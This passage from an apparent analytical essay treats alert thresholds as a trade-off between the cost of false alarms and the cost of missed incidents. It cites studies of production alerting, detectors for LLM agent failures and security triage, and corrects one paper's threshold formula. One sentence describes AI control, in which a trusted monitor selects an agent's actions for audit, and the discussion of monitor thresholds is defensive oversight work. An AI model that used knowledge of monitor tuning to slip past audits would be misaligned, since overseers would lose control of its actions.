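Large companies may have too many alerts to choose k for each one. *AlertGuardian* (2026) examined more than 200 systems at one company and found 200,000 alert rules, 59,607 of them active on a single system. Many used fixed thresholds, some so low that normal fluctuations triggered alerts. Such a company could sort its charts into a few classes by the cost of a failure and give each class its own k. The first tables suggest that classes a factor of ten apart in cost would be precise enough.

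*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that 11.0 per cent of incidents detected by automatic monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6 per cent of those detected by people, and called the monitors' figure notably high. On the invented chart, the share of false alarms at the cheapest limits is about 2 per cent when a failure costs $2, 10 per cent when it costs $20 and 35 per cent when it costs $200. So 11 per cent could be too high or too low, depending on how much missed incidents cost.

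Researchers who build detectors for agents usually fix the false alarm rate and then detect as much as they can. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* does this. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes low false alarm rates as central to AI control, in which a trusted monitor selects an agent's actions for audit. Fixing the rate makes detectors easy to compare, but the developer still has to decide what rate is worth accepting.

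Liu (2026), in *ADE-PRF*, came closer to that decision by counting both mistakes at four alert thresholds on a 100-point health score for agents. Liu writes that the best threshold depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes and recommends none universally, but also calls a threshold of 2 appropriate for routine use. The published counts are enough to work out which threshold is cheapest for a given relative cost.

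| Threshold | False alarms | Missed events | Cheapest when a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,516 | 5,394 | less than 0.95 of a missed event |
| 2 | 1,842 | 6,982 | 0.95 to 1.4 missed events |
| 3 | 1,024 | about 8,110 | 1.4 to 1.8 missed events |
| 5 | 312 | 9,390 | 1.8 to 2.8 missed events |

If a false alarm costs more than about 2.8 missed events, never alerting is cheaper than any of the four. The ranges are this narrow partly because the detector is weak and partly because more than half of the test periods contained a real decline, so they would differ for an agent that rarely declines.

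In computer security, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) sets an explicit cost threshold: analysts act on an alert when its probability of being real reaches C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a missed attack. This is the F/(F + M) threshold for a single decision. The paper also recommends escalating very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold.

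Such formulas are easy to get wrong. In *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions*, Youssef (2025) considers a false alarm that wastes one minute, a missed intrusion that loses ten, and an intrusion rate of 1 per cent, and calculates a threshold of 91 per cent. But the detector's reported probability already accounts for the intrusion rate, and Youssef's formula applies it a second time. The correct threshold is 1/(1 + 10), or 9 per cent. At a probability of 50 per cent, a system with the 91 per cent threshold would ignore the alert and lose five minutes on average, whereas acting on it would lose half a minute on average.
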